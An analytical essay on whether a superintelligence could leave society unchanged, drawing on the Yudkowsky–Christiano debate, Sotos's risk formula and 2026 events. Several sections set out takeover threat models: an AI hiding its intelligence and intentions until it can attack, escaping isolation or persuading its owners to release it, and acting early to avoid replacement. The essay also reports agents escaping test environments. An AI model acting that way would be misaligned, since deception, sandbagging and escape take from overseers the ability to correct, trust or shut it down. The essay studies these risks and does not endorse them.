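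### Would Earth be cheap enough to spare?

People who expect a superintelligence to leave Earth alone often point out how small Earth is. To get as much energy as possible, a superintelligence could build a Dyson shell, a vast collection of solar panels surrounding the Sun. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

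(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If a superintelligence left a gap in the shell for Earth's sunlight, it would lose only that much of its energy income.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would need a reason to give up even a little sunlight. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his wealth would be $77. He could easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. A superintelligence that didn't care about people would likewise have no reason to leave the gap, because it could always do a little more with the extra light.

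A superintelligence that cared about people could find enough energy to keep them alive even in a much smaller solar system. Most of that energy would go to growing food and keeping the planet warm. Yudkowsky notes that the human body itself runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

People might hope to trade for their sunlight. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and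 Sylvania 45.

This calculation compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both countries keep what they have. If Freedonia could save ten hours of work by taking Sylvania's land, it would gain more than the one hour it saves by trading. Horses could still do useful work after cars became common, but that work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them. People would be in the same position if a superintelligence could produce more with their sunlight than they could offer in exchange for it.

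In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that an indifferent superintelligence could kill people without attacking them, because taking all the sunlight would freeze Earth. It might also see people as a threat, since those who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to make everything safe from whatever they built next.

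In a comment replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. The main disadvantage to the AI of sparing people would be the delay needed to keep Earth habitable during rapid industrial growth, which he thinks would be closer to a month than a year. If the AI expected to run for a billion years, a month would be about one part in 12 billion of that time.

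Christiano argues that so few resources are at stake that even a tiny preference about people would matter more. A trillionth of human income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend much more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most of them don't believe in. He finds it hard to imagine being confident that a mind would not care at all about the civilisation that created it. He also thinks trade could be enough to protect people when sparing them takes so few resources. For example, people who survived elsewhere might reward AI systems that had treated humans well.

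Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence that cared about people could spare them, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely it is to care even a little. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a machine leaves a region alone if its concern for the region outweighs what it would gain by taking the resources there. If that gain is 4.5 parts in ten billion, the machine would spare Earth's sunlight as long as people's survival mattered to it at least one two-billionth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun. A machine that didn't care at all would take the sunlight however small the gain.

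Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as giving it human values in full. He accepts that it might care about something similar to people, but then it might replace them with a version it liked better. People are fond of dogs, for example, but have bred some into shapes that no wolf would choose. The Bit Universe has the same problem when w is 2. Christiano recognises that a tiny preference could also be a preference for people to die.

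Christiano nevertheless puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict, especially between AI systems. Suppose two rival systems double their industry every ten days. If one paused for 30 days to protect Earth, it would end up an eighth of the size of its rival. A delay that would otherwise matter little in the long run could therefore lose it a war, even if both systems would rather spare people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly argues that a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of humanity, but that extinction is unlikely.

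### How long could harmless withdrawal last?

An indifferent superintelligence would leave society much as it was only if it had no further use for anything on Earth, faced no threat from people, and could get resources more easily elsewhere.

A superintelligence would need things on Earth most at the beginning, when it would run on computers that people had built and depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. It couldn't withdraw until it had replacements that worked without human help. Until then, it would have to bargain with people, deceive them or take control of what it needed. Once it had its own industry in space, it might never need anything from Earth again.

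People would also be most threatening at the beginning, when they could still switch the machine off. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could reduce the danger from people to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which he thought would take little energy compared with what people already use.

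That might save everyone's life, but it would not leave society alone. To prevent people from building a rival, the superintelligence would have to overrule governments and companies, so it would fail the test of inertness on power. If it left without guarding anyone, people could try again. Yudkowsky points out that if an AI built by OpenAI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. The first superintelligence would then have protected society only until the next one arrived.

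Easier access to resources elsewhere would not protect people if Earth's resources were still worth taking. A superintelligence would also have no nearby substitute for the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the next star is about 4.25 light years away. A superintelligence that moved to the asteroids would therefore still share the Sun with people, at least at first.

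How long this could last depends on how quickly the superintelligence's energy use grew. Suppose it began with one gigawatt, the output of a large power station. After about 20 doublings, if it stayed on Earth, its waste heat would reach 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That would add roughly as much heat as people have so far trapped by adding carbon dioxide to the air. After about 58 doublings, if it moved into space, it would need the Sun's entire output.

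| Time for energy use to double | On Earth: time until its heat seriously affects the climate | In space: time until it needs the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 58 years |
| 5 years | 101 years | 292 years |
| 25 years | 505 years | 1,460 years |

Only 31 doublings separate Earth's share of sunlight from the Sun's whole output, so a machine that kept doubling its energy use could reach that limit sooner than the Sun's size suggests. If it moved into space and doubled its use every five years, it would easily pass the thirty-year test of inertness, but people might lose their sunlight within three centuries. A machine whose goals needed only a fixed amount of energy could share the Sun with people for as long as the Sun lasted.

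## Could a malicious superintelligence make little difference?

A malicious superintelligence might make little difference if it had no means of doing harm, or if people were already so likely to ruin their own civilisation that one more enemy would hardly matter. Still, it seems the least likely kind to leave society as it was. Even a superintelligence with no ill will could take what people need to live, and a malicious one would try to harm them.

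### Minds and means

The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, makes both arguments. He distinguishes a "central system", which thinks, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts on the world. Peripheral systems include missiles, laboratories and even words, since a pamphlet can help start a revolution. A mind with no peripheral systems can't hurt anyone, however clever or cruel it is. It is like a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can barely move or communicate.

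Sotos thinks researchers have worried too much about the central system. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity with no intelligence, and snakes kill about 100,000 people a year with tiny brains. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he had the Soviet security apparatus. He could not have done so in Switzerland.

These examples show that great harm doesn't require great intelligence, but intelligence can still help in getting the means to do harm. Stalin, for instance, needed planning and persuasion to gain control of a security apparatus. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree with Sotos that a system needs some channel of influence, but add that its access can grow. Its operators may give it a larger role, or it may obtain more resources itself. A system's limits when it starts work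 are therefore incomplete evidence of its limits a year later.

Sotos also argues that people already have the most dangerous means of doing harm. He calls software that far exceeds people in only one or a few fields a "savant". A malicious person with a savant program for biology could create a deadly disease without a superintelligence. Sotos reasons that such programs must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in every field, including biology. But this shows only that superhuman skill in biology can't arrive later than superintelligence. Both might first appear in the same system, and its owners might keep it from the public.

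### One more enemy among thousands

To measure how much a superintelligence would add to the danger, Sotos supposes that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ny), because it has to survive every person in every year. Setting this chance to one half and solving for y gives civilisation's median lifetime:

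ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, the median is 231 years. If a superintelligence with the same P joins them, N rises to 3,001 and the median falls by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly proportional to 1/N².

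A machine might be far more dangerous than a typical person. If it were 100 times as likely to end civilisation, Sotos would treat it as equivalent to 100 more people with the means to do so, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". If 3,000 people already had the means, adding the machine would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by about seven and a half years.

In a 2008 survey, researchers who study global catastrophes put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 per cent. Sotos also considers a much deadlier machine, with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation every year. This is equivalent to adding 50,000 people who are able to end civilisation. In a world that already has 3,000 such people, it would cut civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

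The table applies his formula to worlds with different numbers of people who could end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year.

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime | Loss from one more such person | Median with the 5%-a-year machine | Risk over 20 years, without and with that machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,931 years | 69 years | 13.5 years | 0.2% and 64% |
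| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years | 6% and 66% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years | 45% and 80% |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years | 97% and 99% |

The murderous superintelligence makes little difference only in the last row, where civilisation would probably have ended within four years anyway. In the other rows, a superintelligence makes little difference only if it is fairly mild.

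One of Sotos's own examples shows that a single determined enemy can matter more than thousands of reluctant ones. He supposes that ending civilisation would take $1 billion, which 2,755 people and families had in 2021. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15 per cent chance per year, it would be 4.2 years. The same reasoning applies if the enemy is a machine.

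### The ceiling effect

The last row of the table illustrates what Sotos calls a ceiling effect. Risk can't exceed 100 per cent, so if people already had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. He imagines the human risk rising steadily as biotechnology spreads, until a machine could add little to it.

With his main figures, however, the risk over 20 years is only about 6 per cent, so a malicious superintelligence could still raise it a great deal. For 3,000 people to bring it to 99 per cent, each would need an annual chance of about 77 in a million.

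Nobody knows the true numbers. Sotos takes 180,000 from a count of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he accepts that knowledge alone may not be enough to end civilisation. If that many people each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since 2015, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving until now. So its survival is some evidence that the combination of numbers in the last row is too pessimistic. It is almost no evidence against the case with 3,000 people, in which survival was about 97 per cent likely.

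Ending civilisation may also be harder than Sotos assumes. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a research organisation that works on security, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would not be easy for an AI to cause human extinction. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND's researchers found it possible but extremely difficult. Sotos also counts the collapse of civilisation, which would be easier to cause than extinction. But if even collapse is very difficult, few people can bring it about, and the ceiling is far away.

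The two arguments that a malicious superintelligence would make little difference are in tension. The harder it is to end civilisation, the more likely a malicious machine is to fail. But greater difficulty also means that fewer people could do it, so any machine that could would account for a larger share of the total risk.

Sotos concludes that society should focus on reducing N and P. Vetting laboratory staff might lower the risk from humans without stopping a machine, which would move the world up the table, to where a superintelligence matters more, whereas better protection against epidemics would help against both. Sotos prefers defences that assume the worst of any potential attacker, so that a newly created "Stalin-oriented superintelligence" would be somewhere more like Switzerland.

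Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could foresee and evade any defence people devised. Sotos replies that it might not foresee everything, and that even a perfect plan may require things that don't exist yet, such as transmitters every thousand feet around the world. While the superintelligence waited for these, people would have a chance to stop it. But he also expects attack to stay ahead of defence in biology, because defenders must prepare for every possible disease and their treatments must be safe. So his hope depends on people preparing before an attack begins.

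### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the superintelligence as one more person acting alone, which shortens civilisation's median lifetime by only 28 days. But a machine that people can talk to may change what they are able or willing to do. If it taught another 3,000 people how to end civilisation, the median lifetime would fall by about 115 years, from 231 to 116, even if the machine never attacked anyone itself. It might also protect civilisation by exposing other people's plots. Sotos dismisses the idea of building a benevolent superintelligence to protect civilisation as a literal *deus ex machina*.

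A million copies of the machine, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance per year, would cut the median wait to about eight months. But copies with the same goals and information would probably make the same decision, so counting them as one actor might be more accurate. That actor could be much more dangerous than one person, because all the copies could attack at once. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that systems built on the same model can fail together, and they refuse to assume that different catastrophes are independent.

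Sotos also keeps P constant and counts mainly the means that already exist. He recognises that a superintelligence might invent new ones, but thinks it wouldn't need to, because people have left so many dangerous means unguarded. This is a good reason to guard them, but a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to add little danger, because once people had guarded them, most of the remaining danger might come from its inventions.

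The formula also measures only the risk of extinction or collapse, which Sotos defines as a profound loss of technological capacity. A malicious machine that killed ten million people or installed a dictator would not change the median lifetime if civilisation kept its technology, but it would still fail the tests of social inertness on deaths or power. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment, in which people irreversibly lose all real influence over the future, as a separate kind of catastrophe. It could happen to a healthy, rich population. So even if Sotos is right that superintelligence hardly affects the risk of collapse, it could still have a large effect on society.

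### The trouble with total isolation

By Sotos's reasoning, completely isolating a malicious superintelligence from the world would make it harmless but also useless. Nobody could ask it a question and read the answer, because the answer would give it a way to affect the world. Even watching it silently might influence what the observers did next.

A superintelligent machine could have a great deal of influence even through a very narrow channel. Suppose a company has a list of a million possible drugs and lets the machine answer only "yes" or "no". Twenty answers can identify one drug, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Those answers might save years of research if the machine were helpful, but by relying on them the company would also risk letting a malicious machine choose a drug with a dangerous effect that took years to appear.

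This risk is smaller when people can easily check the machine's answers. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a malicious machine would find it hard to do harm with a false one. Long-term side effects of following its advice are much harder to rule out. The owners could limit the machine to questions whose answers they can check, but they would lose much of its value in medicine, business and politics.

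The machine's owners would also have to keep to that limit. They would have a strong reason to relax it if the machine appeared able to cure cancer, and a competitor with looser rules might earn more. The machine might also persuade someone to let it out. Its owners could make this harder by withholding all information about people, but the machine would then know too little to help with most human problems.

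Isolation can also fail without anyone deciding to relax it. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. A superintelligence would probably be better at finding gaps in its isolation, though a machine with no network connection would have fewer to find.

### A hostile machine that waits

A malicious superintelligence might leave society alone until it is capable enough for an attack to succeed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's account of a debate between the two, gives an example. Suppose an AI wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it thinks it will need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to wait a year, until its IQ reaches 800. If it expects people to switch it off once they realise how capable it is, it will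 also pretend to be less intelligent.

During that year, the machine would do less useful work than it could, so the economy would grow more slowly than it otherwise would. Economists might conclude that intelligence mattered less than people had thought. According to Alexander, an outside observer would repeatedly see little change, and then everything would change at once.

Christiano expects more warning. He predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. According to Alexander, output currently doubles about every 25 years, or grows about 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano reasons that shortly before people can build something powerful, they can build a slightly weaker version that is already useful. He still thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is about one in three.

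Yudkowsky replies that the weaker versions might have little visible effect. AI might be able to drive cars safely years before governments allow it to, while an attack would not need their approval. He also thinks that abilities can appear suddenly. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to spaceships.

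Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to invent things, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at it may never have been made. AI companies are trying to build useful machines, and would make any simple change that greatly improved their products. This is a reason to expect the economic effects of AI to grow gradually. The argument is weaker if a machine hides its abilities, because the company can't sell abilities it doesn't know about.

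Christiano's general point applies to deception too. Before a machine could hide its intentions perfectly, there would probably be machines that hid theirs badly. Developers might catch them, but would then have to respond well. If they only trained a machine until they no longer saw signs of hostility, it might be harmless, or it might have learned to hide its hostility better.

Years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that a superintelligence was harmless. Suppose we initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is hostile. A harmless machine would never attack. The table shows the probability that the machine is hostile if it has not attacked after one year and after ten.

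| Chance that a hostile machine stays quiet in any year | Hostile, after one quiet year | Hostile, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 49% | 37% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Ten quiet years would almost rule out an impatient enemy, but would tell us nothing about one that was certain to wait that long.

Waiting is also risky for the machine, because its owners might replace it with a newer model or a rival superintelligence might act first. A machine that expected its owners to delete it in six months could not wait a year for a better weapon. It would have to escape, attack early or hope that its replacement had similar goals. A developer that often replaced its models might therefore force a hostile one to act before it was ready. The machine would have less reason to hurry if the developer kept old models in storage and might run them again.

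A hidden malicious superintelligence would count as socially inert until it acted, as long as it had not already changed who held power. It could still be inert after one year but completely fail to meet the definition the next.

### Would extinction be a Singularity?

Suppose a superintelligence killed everyone without inventing anything or improving itself. Society would have changed as much as it could, but whether this would be a Singularity depends on the definition.

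| Meaning of "Singularity" | Would this extinction count? |
|---|---|
| The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity would already have happened when the machine arrived |
| An intelligence explosion | No, because the machine didn't improve itself or build a better successor |
| Accelerating technological change | No, because technological progress would probably stop |
| An event horizon, beyond which old models fail | Partly, because models of society would no longer describe anything |
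| An upheaval in human affairs, driven by greater-than-human intelligence | Yes, if it was quick and the machine caused it |

In a reply to his critics, Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, so this extinction would not count as one. It fits von Neumann's wording better, because human affairs "could not continue" after it, though he was talking about accelerating technology.

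Vinge's event horizon is the hardest case, because a world without people might be easier to predict in some ways. Existing models of ecology and engineering would describe fairly well how forests would spread and dams would eventually fail.

The last definition requires greater-than-human intelligence to drive the change. If an ordinary person used savant software to kill everyone, that would not be a Singularity. If a superintelligence did so by the same means, the event would meet the definition, although the superintelligence's intelligence might have contributed little to the result.

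A superintelligence that killed everyone without accelerating technology would also endanger itself, because it would still depend on people for power and repairs. If it wanted to survive, it would first have to build robots to replace them, which might transform the economy before any attack. Extinction without such a transformation is therefore more likely to come from a machine that doesn't care whether it survives, or from one that makes a mistake.

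## Would an inert superintelligence still change society through people's reactions?

A superintelligence that never acts can still affect people who know about it. Investors may buy or sell shares, governments may pass laws, and rival companies may try to build their own. The test of social inertness also includes these effects, so a superintelligence could fail it without doing anything.

### If nobody recognises it

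People can't easily tell that a machine is superintelligent until it does something. If a newly trained system ignored every question, its developers would probably conclude that the training run had failed, look for a bug and delete the system. They might also decide that their method didn't work and spend less on larger models. But an ordinary failed run would have the same effects, so the system's superintelligence would make almost no difference.

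A machine that did well on tests but did nothing else would be easier to recognise, though people might still disagree about it. On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and added, "Welcome to the singularity." The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

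Press reports disagreed about the result that prompted Musk's comment. El Cronista reports that an Anthropic researcher had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, made with the AI model Claude. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Claude had only improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and that the hypothesis remained unsolved. It adds that there is no universally agreed technical threshold for superintelligence.

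The American government has made official recognition of superintelligence harder to interpret. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it covers ordinary software. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress could make law.

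People react to what they believe, so a false report of a superintelligence could have the same effects as a true one. A real arrival therefore makes less difference if many people already believe that a superintelligence exists. Suppose a government would start an emergency programme if it became convinced that one existed. If the chance of it starting the programme were 60 per cent without a real superintelligence and 90 per cent with one, the real superintelligence would have raised that chance by only 30 percentage points.

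Beliefs about superintelligence have affected policy for years. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, noted that talk of superintelligence had reached congressional hearings and a meeting of the UN Security Council. He worried that it would draw attention away from existing problems and make leaders more willing to accept policies with serious drawbacks, such as requiring a licence to train advanced AI. If no superintelligence existed in 2023, one can't have caused these effects.

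### Money spent in advance

Companies are already spending heavily because they expect more capable AI. The table, based on Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), shows how the four largest spenders changed their plans for 2026. The figures cover all capital spending, but most of the increase is for AI.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
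| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | At least $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | At least $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft lowered its plan because other firms were late delivering data-centre capacity. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

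Much of this spending would happen without a superintelligence, because the companies can sell ordinary AI services. If news of one led them to spend a fifth more, the extra would be about $146 billion a year, or about half a per cent of American output. Few people other than chipmakers and builders would notice.

Share prices could react more strongly. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms grew from 24 to 40 per cent of the American stock market's value between 2022 and 2025. If investors expected a superintelligence to earn enormous profits soon, and AI shares rose by half, the whole market would rise by 20 per cent. If they learned that it refused to work, and AI shares halved, the market would fall by 20 per cent.

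Investors were already nervous in October 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 per cent of its value in one day after its results fell short of expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, says the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in value after publishing their results. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in.

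A crash would also hurt lenders, because AI firms raised $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that a fall in share prices could make borrowing harder and reduce investment and demand. So a superintelligence could contribute to a recession just by disappointing people.

Households can also react in advance. People who expect AI to make them richer may spend more now, while those who expect to lose their jobs may save. Aldasoro and colleagues say that standard economic models predict more spending and higher inflation, but that fear of unemployment could reduce or reverse this effect.

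The race to build AI also uses electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Producing the extra 530 terawatt-hours a year would take about 60 one-gigawatt power stations running all year. An idle superintelligence that drew one gigawatt would use less than 9 terawatt-hours a year, so the race could use far more electricity than the machine. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) warns that energy shortages could delay the spread of AI and keep inflation higher.

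Data centres have also become an election issue. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters from both parties opposed letting them expand without limits, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump still said he would keep promoting their construction.

### Political reactions in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

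The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. One signatory from Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred planning to panicking. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing.

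On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

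In early October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It first met at the end of October to discuss how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The American treasury secretary said that at their next summit, in Shenzhen in November, the two countries agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. A day earlier, he had told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido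 de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

These events show that AI can draw a lot of political attention while few binding rules change. They are weaker evidence about an inert superintelligence, because governments were responding partly to systems that had acted. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. A superintelligence that had never acted would probably cause less alarm.

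But a rival country might not believe that the machine was idle. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how the US or China could assure the other that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. Similarly, even if a government truthfully said that the superintelligence in its laboratory did nothing, a rival might start an emergency programme to build its own, or consider attacking the laboratory first.

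### The example of Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 84 kilograms, sent out radio beeps for three weeks and burned up in the atmosphere after three months. Within a year, the United States had founded the space agency NASA and the defence research agency now called DARPA. It had also passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages.

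The timing alone doesn't prove that Sputnik caused these changes. The United States was already planning its own satellite, and officials had begun work on an education bill before the launch. But Congress had repeatedly rejected broader federal aid to schools. Stewart McClure, who worked for the Senate committee responsible for education, later told a Senate historian that after the launch he had urged the committee's chairman to present education as a matter of defence. This is good evidence that Sputnik helped the bill to pass.

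The public demonstration seems to have mattered more than the military facts. Americans reacted much less strongly to the Soviet Union's announcement of a successful intercontinental missile test in August 1957 than to Sputnik. Still, they feared Sputnik largely because a hostile government had built the rocket that carried it. An inert superintelligence might likewise cause alarm because of what its builders could make next.

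A more recent case may involve AI. In December 2026, Zvi's *AI #197* reported that American security agencies and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agencies cited recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi linked the episode to AI's growing abilities but was waiting for a clearer picture before covering it in full. If a machine only proved that a common encryption method could be broken, people might have to replace that method everywhere, even if the machine had never decrypted anything.

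Knowledge of a superior machine can also change individual lives. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he said that even the best human player could not beat AI. But most professionals carried on playing, so his decision doesn't show that people would generally give up work that a machine could do better.

### Why developers would replace it

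Even if people reacted calmly, other superintelligences would probably follow the first inert one. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build systems that do useful work, and an inert system would earn them nothing. Its owners could retrain it, modify it, or discard it and start again. If they published its test results, other developers would learn that superintelligence was possible, and a description of the training method would help them build one.

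Competition would make it hard for everyone to stop. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI says in *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* (The Indian Express) that companies and countries have an interest in accelerating as much as they can, even if this is bad for humanity as a whole.

For society to stay much as it was, all the successors would have to be inert too. Suppose that there are 20 of them and that each has a 10 per cent chance of not being inert. If these chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are inert is

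0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. The table shows how this result depends on the two numbers.

| Number of successors | Each has a 2% chance of not being inert | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

The chances may not be independent. If the successors tend to be alike, it is more likely that all of them will be inert. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that some general limit makes every superintelligence inert, and that otherwise each has an even chance of not being inert. Each successor still has a 10 per cent chance of not being inert, but the chance that all 20 are inert is 80 per cent, compared with 12 per cent if the chances are independent.

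Deliberate variety has the opposite effect. Suppose developers try 20 different designs, and exactly two of them will produce a system that isn't inert, though nobody knows which. Each design again has a 10 per cent chance of producing such a system, but the 20 systems can't all be inert.

Developers would also learn from their failures. If the first successor had a 10 per cent chance of not being inert, and this rose by five percentage points with each attempt, the chance that the first seven successors were all inert would be about 13 per cent.

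The replacement argument is strongest against apathetic superintelligence, because developers would look for designs that act. It is weaker against unimpressive superintelligence, because every successor would share the same limits. A superintelligence designed to limit its own impact would be easier to replace, since a competitor could leave out the limit.

### How long one developer's restraint could last

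A developer might keep its inert superintelligence and decide not to build another. That restraint would matter only until others caught up. One measure of how long this takes is how far the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best AI models overall.

In October 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models were about three months behind the most advanced models on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, and most of the best Chinese models are open. If similar lags applied to superintelligence, people might be able to download an equally capable model three to seven months after the first one ran. Users could then retrain it to act, whatever its original developer wanted.

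These estimates come from test scores for ordinary models, and the lag could be longer for a superintelligence. The developers of open models might lack enough computing power, or might decide that one was too dangerous to release. Zvi's comments in December also assumed that American companies' closed models had a large lead. But even a two-year lag would be short compared with the thirty-year test of social inertness.

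### What could keep the effects small

Reactions and replacements could have little effect if the developer kept the system secret. Investors and governments would have no news to react to, and competitors would not learn that their goal was possible. If each person who knew the secret had a 2 per cent chance per year of revealing it, ten people would have about a 36 per cent chance of keeping it for five years, but 100 people would have less than one chance in 20,000. Secrecy is therefore more plausible for a small team than for a large company, and it wouldn't stop competitors from succeeding independently.

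Governments could also limit who may build a successor. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened the rules on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Unlike the White House accord, these restrictions have legal force. But they don't stop American companies from building a successor, and limits on every country would need an agreement that does not yet exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times.

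A limit on chips would also become harder to enforce as software improved. If the computing needed to train a given system fell by two-thirds each year, a project that took 100,000 chips at first would take about 400 after five years. Governments could inspect a few hundred large data centres without disturbing most people's lives, but having to monitor every small company with 400 chips might itself change society.

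Developers might also fail to repeat the result. In March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Utah set aside about $5 million for research, and laboratories around the world tried to copy the experiment. Most failed, and in November a federal panel advised against special funding. The excitement faded without much effect on the energy industry.

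A superintelligence would differ from cold fusion because its owners could copy the original system instead of training another. They could use the copies to convince sceptics and to experiment with changes. So even if nobody could repeat the training, the effects would stay small only if nobody could modify the original to make it act.
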